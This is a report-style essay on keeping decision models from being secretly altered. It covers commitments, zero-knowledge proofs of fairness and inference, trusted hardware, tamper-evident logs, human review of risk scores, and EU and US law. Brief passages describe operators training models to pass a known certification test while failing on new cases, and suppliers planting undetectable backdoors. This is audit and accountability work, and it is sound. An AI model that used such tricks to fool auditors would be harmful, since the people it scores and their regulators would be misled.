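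The operator still knows the agreed set of cases. If they are not typical of its real customers, it can treat those cases fairly and keep treating everyone else unfairly. Running the model on encrypted cases would hide them completely, but this usually takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model. Check questions may also be hard to get for some systems. An auditor can apply for a loan under an ordinary name, but can't enter immigration detention just to see what the tool recommends. It would be more realistic to collect decision letters from people the operator has already judged.

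### Fixing the model in advance

A commitment is a short published code that ties an operator to one version of a model without revealing the model. The operator computes the code from the model file and a long random number. Anyone who later receives both can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches. If an agency commits to its fraud score in January and quietly lowers the threshold from 4 to 3 in March, the altered model will not match the January code.

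The random number prevents guessing. The invented fraud score in the first section has three weights and a threshold. If each is a whole number from 1 to 10, the score has only 10,000 possible versions. Without the random number, anyone could quickly compute the code for every version and find the match.

A commitment by itself does not show that the agency used the committed model on a particular person. In 2017 Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, so that an operator could keep its rule secret and still show that it had applied the same rule to everyone.

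A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a company wants to convince a colour-blind auditor that two balls have different colours, without saying which is which. The auditor hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. The company then says whether the auditor swapped them, and they repeat the test twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, the company could only guess, and would be right all twenty times about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the auditor is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which colour each ball is.

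Proofs about models apply the same principle to arithmetic. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to keep its claims model secret. The insurer commits to the model and proves to an auditor that it is accurate enough. Each customer who later makes a claim receives a decision and a proof that the committed model produced it from that customer's data. If the insurer had switched to a harsher model, it could not produce a valid proof.

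### Proofs of fairness and how long they take

The first systems were slow. *FairProof* (2024) proves that a small neural network treats similar people alike. In a comparison with its own system, *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lists *FairProof*'s time as almost four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters.

OATH does most of the work after the decision. Each customer's query produces a commitment, so the company cannot alter its record of the query later. The auditor then picks a random sample of past queries, and the company proves that the committed model gave those answers and that the gap between groups is small enough. The sample size hardly grows with the number of customers. Because the auditor tests cases the company has already decided, the company cannot prepare a second model for the audit.

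*FairZK* (2025) proves a statement about fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the people it scores, without testing individual cases. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) measured the demographic parity gap on real US mortgage applications, splitting them into 32 batches with a separate proof for each. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap.

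| System | Size of the test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | 130 parameters | 236 seconds while the customer waits |
| OATH | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds while the customer waits, then 9.7 seconds per query on average for the audit |
| *FairZK* | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for one proof about the whole model |
| ZK-SR117 | 32,768 mortgage applications | 32 proofs, each under 4 seconds |

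These systems prove different things on different computers, so their times are only roughly comparable. Still, the proofs are fast enough for many of the models in this report. With OATH, auditing a scorecard-like logistic regression model takes about five milliseconds per query. An agency that publishes its scorecard doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

A valid proof of a model's test results covers only the cases in the test, so an operator who sees those cases first can still get a bad model certified. Luck and colleagues showed that an operator can choose training data so that the model does well on a known test and badly on new people from the same population. One of their models could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and score under 30% on new cases. An insurer could use such a model to refuse valid claims.

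Common statistical checks on the training data did not reliably catch this. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. Their remedy is to make the operator commit to its model before fresh test cases are drawn, independently of the model and its training data. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also has the operator commit to its model and training data before auditors choose their questions. An auditor who reuses old test cases or takes them from a public dataset loses this protection.

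### Proofs for language models

Language models do far more arithmetic per decision. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an earlier system that took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), which the model had written in less than a tenth of a second. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove the output of a model with 7 billion parameters, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method is much faster because it checks only sampled parts of the calculation, but it must reveal some of the model's weights.

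Generating these proofs has quickly become faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed about 30 trillionths of a second per parameter for each token, and that a newer system called FlashProve needs 0.56, partly because it runs on a faster chip. For a résumé of 1,000 tokens and a model with 13 billion active parameters, a proof would take about six and a half minutes with zkLLM and seven seconds with FlashProve. That may be acceptable for a hiring decision, but it would be far too slow for a chatbot. As of September 2026, none of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined offered such proofs.

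Many of these systems prove a version of the model that uses rounded whole numbers. Its answers can differ from those of the model that actually runs, so an honest company might be unable to prove a genuine answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a way to check the real calculation, in which the company commits to a record of it and proves random samples. Making a proof for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

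Song's method aims to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model. With its default settings, it accepts a response even if just under half of the calculation is wrong or just under half of the tokens are replaced. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth multiplies the work of producing the proof by about 6.6. Such tolerance may be fine for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it is a serious weakness for a job applicant. Changing "interview" to "reject" in a 200-token recommendation might alter only one or two tokens, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

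### Trusted hardware

An operator can avoid most of the computation a proof requires by running its model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and an auditor can check the signature remotely. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for language models that help assess grant applications, on the grounds that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for models of the necessary size.

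Uddin and colleagues note that models run at almost normal speed inside such hardware, while a proof adds seconds to each batch. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection before, with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel processors. Song adds that the method ties an operator to particular chips. For a regulator that mainly worries about a lender swapping models, trusting a chipmaker is probably a reasonable compromise. It would be less reasonable if the operator were a government that could pressure the manufacturer.

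### False inputs and unjust rules

Proofs and trusted hardware would have helped in some of the earlier cases. If a Chinese health code had needed a proof that its colour came from the published infection rule, officials in Zhengzhou could not have turned a depositor's code red just by overwriting the result. They would have had to enter a false record of an infection or contact, which the depositor could have disputed.

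Proofs would not have helped much with the donor criteria in Houston or the false answers in Colombia, because a proof shows that a program processed its inputs correctly but does not show whether the inputs were true.

Honest mistakes in the data cause the same problem. Uddin and colleagues found that their calculation treated a placeholder code in the mortgage records as a real value, which distorted the demographic parity gap. They noticed the error because it also disrupted the proofs. A less extreme error might have gone unnoticed, and the auditor would have received a valid proof of the wrong number. They then published the rule they used to clean the data so that others can check it.

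A commitment also preserves whatever the model contained when the operator committed to it, including any undetectable backdoor a supplier had planted. A proof of what the model recommended does not stop a supervisor from overriding the recommendation.

A proof also cannot show that a rule is fair to the people it judges. ICE could have committed to the 2017 version of its detention tool and proved that every recommendation followed the committed rules. The tool would still not have recommended release for any low-risk detainee, and each of them would have received a valid proof that it had treated them like the others.

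## Change records, human review and legal rights, 2016 to 2026

An operator can make a model much harder to alter in secret, without cryptographic proofs, by keeping good records and dividing the work sensibly. These measures suit rule-based scores as well as learned models.

### Controls inside the organisation

The table lists six controls, the alterations each one covers, and a documented case that it might have exposed or prevented.

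| Control | What it covers | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of every version | Weights, features and thresholds | Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model |
| Logs that nobody can rewrite | Facts, results and overrides | Red codes for bank customers in Zhengzhou |
| Approval by two people | Weights, thresholds and instructions, or important facts about one person | Grok's instructions, donor criteria in Houston |
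| Keeping data entry away from those who gain | Facts and training records | Poverty scores in Colombia |
| Rerunning past cases | Weights, thresholds and training data | ICE's removal of release recommendations |
| Alarms on outcomes and overrides | Anything that affects many people | The step at 47 points in Colombia |

A dated copy of a decision model should include the weights, the threshold, the features and the rules for cleaning the data. It should also include the training records for a learned model, and the written instructions for a language model. An employer that rents a language model can't copy it, so the employer has to store the model's answers. When the Dutch tax administration wrongly denied using nationality to select applicants, a dated copy would have let its regulator find the feature immediately.

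A log records who entered, edited or overrode something, and when. It is of little use if the person it incriminates can edit it. To make tampering detectable, the software can store a fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. An official who deletes an entry then has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the deletion. A computer can do this in a moment, so the operator also sends the latest fingerprint every evening to an outside body, whose copy the official cannot change. In Zhengzhou, such a log would have shown whether officials overwrote the colours or entered information about infections, but not that the information was false.

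Two-person approval works best when the software blocks a change until a second person approves it, because a written policy is easier to bypass. xAI said whoever changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 had circumvented its review process. The second person must also be free to refuse. Five officials took part in issuing the red codes in Zhengzhou, but two of them had ordered the other three to do it.

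People who enter the data should not benefit from the result, even if the benefit is not personal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a two-year study of a child welfare agency that used an assessment called CANS to score children's mental health needs. The scores affected foster parents' pay. Good homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the scores to increase it. An independent assessor would have had less reason to do this, though the agency would still have been short of foster homes.

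Before a new version goes live, the operator can run it on old cases and list every decision that changes. Suppose that in the invented fraud score example, 30 of 1,000 past claimants had filed late and moved, and 50 had only an income discrepancy. Doubling the weight on moving would change 30 decisions, all about people who had moved. Lowering the threshold to 3 instead would change 80. A reviewer can question these changes before any claimant gets a letter. The same test can reveal the effects of poisoned training data, but not a backdoor.

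Alarms detect changes only after they take effect. If an office normally investigates 10% of 2,000 claims a month, chance alone will nearly always keep the number between 160 and 240. An alarm set to go off outside that range would catch a lowered threshold that raised the number to 300. It would miss a new weight that added 30 people who had moved and dropped 30 who had not, without changing the total, unless the office also tracked how many of the people it investigated had moved.

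Override rates need an alert for sudden falls as well as rises, because a fall like ICE's in 2014 may only mean that the operator has changed the scores to suit its staff.

An alarm can also go off when nobody has changed the model. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people working on machine learning for public agencies in five countries for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*. They recommend tools to track changes in data that an agency gets from elsewhere. If another agency starts defining "employed" differently, scores may shift suddenly, and a record of the new definition would explain the shift without a search for someone to blame.

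All these controls protect an operator from its staff, its suppliers and outsiders. They do much less to restrain the person in charge, who can order a harmful change, get it approved and log it correctly.

Someone outside the organisation therefore has to see the records. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose independent audits against published criteria, with at least some results made public. They prefer to have the operator run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. That concern is reasonable when the operator is honest, but an auditor dealing with a dishonest operator also needs direct access.

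### What human reviewers notice

Many operators point out that a person makes the final decision. Human review protects people from an altered model only if the reviewer notices that a score is wrong, or at least doesn't follow it.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A machine-learning model with 460 features scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home within two years. The risk was less than 5% for children who scored below 9 and 35% for those who scored 20.

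The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams discussed each report before looking up its score. The researchers transcribed 41 recorded meetings covering 207 reports.

Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle. One described a score of 12 as "a very neutral number for me". When a score did not match their judgment, they usually blamed faults in the model, such as giving too much weight to a family's past or a parent's drinking. The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed the decision. In both, with scores of 16 and 20, a team that had meant to take no further action decided to have the report investigated.

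The researchers also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from its margin of error suggests that the odds of an investigation for a child with the highest score could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 3 times those for a child with the lowest. The transcripts are better evidence because they record people explaining why they were ignoring the score. However, they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

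These caseworkers probably would not have noticed if someone had manipulated the model. Some did not know which records the score used, and some expected a parent's criminal record to raise it, although the model did not use criminal records. If someone had doubled the weight on earlier reports about a family, caseworkers would have taken the strange new scores as further evidence of the faults they already saw in the model. They would have ignored many of the scores, which would have protected families, but nobody would have reported a fault.

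ICE's officers, by contrast, almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The procedure may be part of the reason. The Colorado teams reached their own view before seeing a number, while ICE's tool produced a recommendation and supervisors had to give a reason for rejecting it. The two groups also differ in training, management and the people they deal with, so it is hard to say how much the procedure matters.

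Other child welfare workers have paid more attention to scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Showing supervisors the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, so following the score seems to have helped there. But anyone who could push a family's score to the top could also make foster care more likely for that family's children.

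*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) comes closest to testing how reviewers handle a faulty model. It studied a child maltreatment hotline whose tool had displayed some wrong scores, and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This is encouraging, but someone tampering with a model could choose scores that look plausible.

Reviewers may also use scores for their own purposes. Judges in four large US criminal courts, interviewed for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive conditions before trial. ICE's officers likewise followed recommendations to detain far more readily than recommendations to release. If this pattern is common, human review protects less against a score someone has raised than against one someone has lowered, even though a person facing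 detention needs more protection against a raised score.

An operator could have its reviewers record a decision before they see the score and another afterwards, to learn how often the score changes their decisions and in which direction.

### EU data protection law, 2016 to 2025

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It covers rule-based scores as well as learned models. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information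 about the logic involved".

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that an operator could avoid the rule by adding a human who approved whatever the model produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, which withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

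This makes evidence of how reviewers use recommendations legally important. A European agency whose staff almost never departed from a recommendation would probably fall under Article 22, while Douglas County's score probably would not, because caseworkers largely ignored it.

It was still unclear how much an operator had to explain. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the court in the SCHUFA case, thought people should learn both the method and the reasons for their own result. The court answered this in February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the data had actually been used. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining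 how different data would have changed the result might be.

Such an explanation can hide a change to the model. The invented claimant filed late and recently moved. If the agency either doubles the weight on moving or lowers the threshold to 3, it can truthfully tell her that it would not have investigated her if she had not moved. That explanation omits the fact that the agency would not have investigated her last year. To find this out, she has to ask how the agency would have treated the same facts under the earlier version of the model, and the ruling does not clearly entitle her to an answer.

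A regulator has more power than an individual to investigate. It can demand the records, order changes and impose fines, as the Dutch data protection authority did over childcare benefits.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide on jobs, credit, public benefits and migration. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover a hand-written score like ICE's.

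In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, have until August 2028. The table shows the position in December 2026 for the models that screen people.

| Duty | What it involves | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system automatically records events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications | Postponed |
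| Human oversight | Staff can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it | Postponed |
| Robustness | The supplier takes measures against poisoned data, tampered components and manipulated inputs | Postponed |
| Substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or changes the system's purpose, requires a new assessment | Little effect until the postponed duties apply |
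| Impact assessment | Public bodies, and lenders and insurers in some cases, assess the risks to people's rights before first use | Postponed |
| Explanation | A person can ask what role the system played in a decision | Unclear |

The logging rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, could help uncover a changed weight if the change counts as a substantial modification. But it does not require tamper-proof logs. Operators also need to keep logs for only six months unless other rules require longer, and the public did not learn about ICE's 2017 change until a year later.

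Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the "main elements of the decision", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must rest on the system's output and have serious effects, but it does not have to be solely automated. Article 86 could therefore help people who would struggle to use Article 22 of the GDPR because a human reviewer seriously considered their cases.

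It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the part of the law that defines them. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right.

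If an operator puts a model into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender with an older model therefore has a reason to describe every change as minor. Lowering a threshold could greatly change who gets a loan, but the lender could still argue that the design had not changed.

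The amendment makes some monitoring easier. It lets operators use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, where this is strictly necessary and they meet safeguards. It also confirms that equality bodies can obtain documents through the authorities that supervise AI systems, but many of those documents will not be required until the postponed duties apply.

### The Council of Europe's method

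The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has published the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a method for assessing AI systems before and during use. In its four parts, the operator examines the system and its setting, consults people the system may affect, assesses the possible harm and plans how to reduce it. The operator judges a harm by how serious and how likely it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

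Applying the method to ICE's removal of the release option would have identified a severe harm, since nobody can give back weeks in detention. The mitigation plan also includes repeated reviews, which could cover a new weight or threshold. But the method is not legally binding, so an operator can skip the review or keep it private. The Council's ministers approved the method in February 2025 and the detailed lists of risk factors a year later.

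### Due process and notice in the United States

The US Constitution requires governments to follow a fair procedure before they take away someone's liberty or property. Courts decide what procedure is fair by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and the burden on the government. The requirement applies to public agencies but not to private lenders or employers.

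In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a COMPAS reoffending score at sentencing, although the company kept the weights secret. One reason was that the defendant could check the answers about himself that were used to calculate the score. That check would expose a false answer but not an altered weight. The court also required warnings about the score's limits and said the score must not decide the sentence.

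Other courts have been stricter. In 2016 a federal judge found Idaho's formula for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities so unreliable that it violated due process. In 2017 another federal judge allowed Houston teachers to go to trial over a secret statistical model that the school district used to judge their performance. The teachers had no real way to check their scores. The district had warned them that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the model, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

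Administrative law can require an agency to announce a change in advance. Arkansas began using an algorithm in 2016 to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. A state judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the agency had not given the public proper notice. Federal agencies must usually publish a proposal and invite comments before adopting a binding rule, but not before issuing policy statements or internal procedures. ICE could argue that a tool that only advises its officers is an internal procedure, but detainees could answer that officers hardly ever rejected a recommendation to detain.

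Some state and local rules are more specific. Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk scores opens the records behind the scores to public inspection and lets defendants review every calculation in their own score. Companies cannot use trade secrecy to withhold this material from a party to the case. California's employment rules, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain hiring tools. Lam and colleagues, who work partly for an auditing company, have carried out such audits.

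| Rule | Must the operator disclose a changed weight or threshold? | Who can find out? | What can the person do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Not routinely | Regulators and courts, and partly the person | Seek an explanation, contest the decision, complain or sue for damages |
| EU AI Act, once fully in force | Not to the public | Supervisory authorities, and equality bodies through them | Seek an explanation or complain |
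| HUDERIA | No | Anyone the operator chooses to tell | Nothing under the method itself |
| US due process | Only if a fair hearing requires it | A person who sues a public agency | Ask a court for a new decision or an order to stop |
| US administrative law | Yes, if the change is a binding rule | The public | Ask a court to strike it down |
| Idaho's pretrial law | Its records must be open | The public, and defendants in more detail | Challenge the score in court |
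| California's employment rules | No, but the employer must keep the data | Investigators and people who sue | Bring a discrimination claim |
| New York City's hiring law | No, only a summary of the latest audit | The public | Complain to the city |

### Cost, trade secrets and public security

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that delaying these requirements only postpones the problem. The EU gave cost as a reason for the delay, since companies did not yet have the technical standards that set out how to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

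This argument is a good one against vague duties and expensive paperwork, but a weak one against keeping old versions of a model, which takes only a little storage. Operators can also save effort by choosing a simpler model. Two tax agencies in the study by Veale and colleagues could have built more complex models but often chose simpler ones that their staff would accept. A police contractor cut a model from 18,000 features to 8. A small town may still struggle to find a second qualified person to approve changes, but it could share one with neighbouring towns.

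Trade secrecy is a better reason to hide a whole model than to hide a change to it. A lender could announce, without publishing any numbers, that it now gives more weight to missed payments. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see. Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit, and credit scoring has remained a healthy business. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a wrong decision without an explanation.

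Public security is the hardest objection to answer, because smugglers could learn from published change records what border officers have stopped looking for. The AI Act allows for this by keeping the registration of many police and migration systems non-public.

An agency could instead report each change to a judge or inspector immediately and publish it later, when it is less useful to criminals. The delay would have to be short where people are losing their liberty. With a one-year delay, the public would have learned of ICE's 2017 change hardly any sooner than it did from the press.
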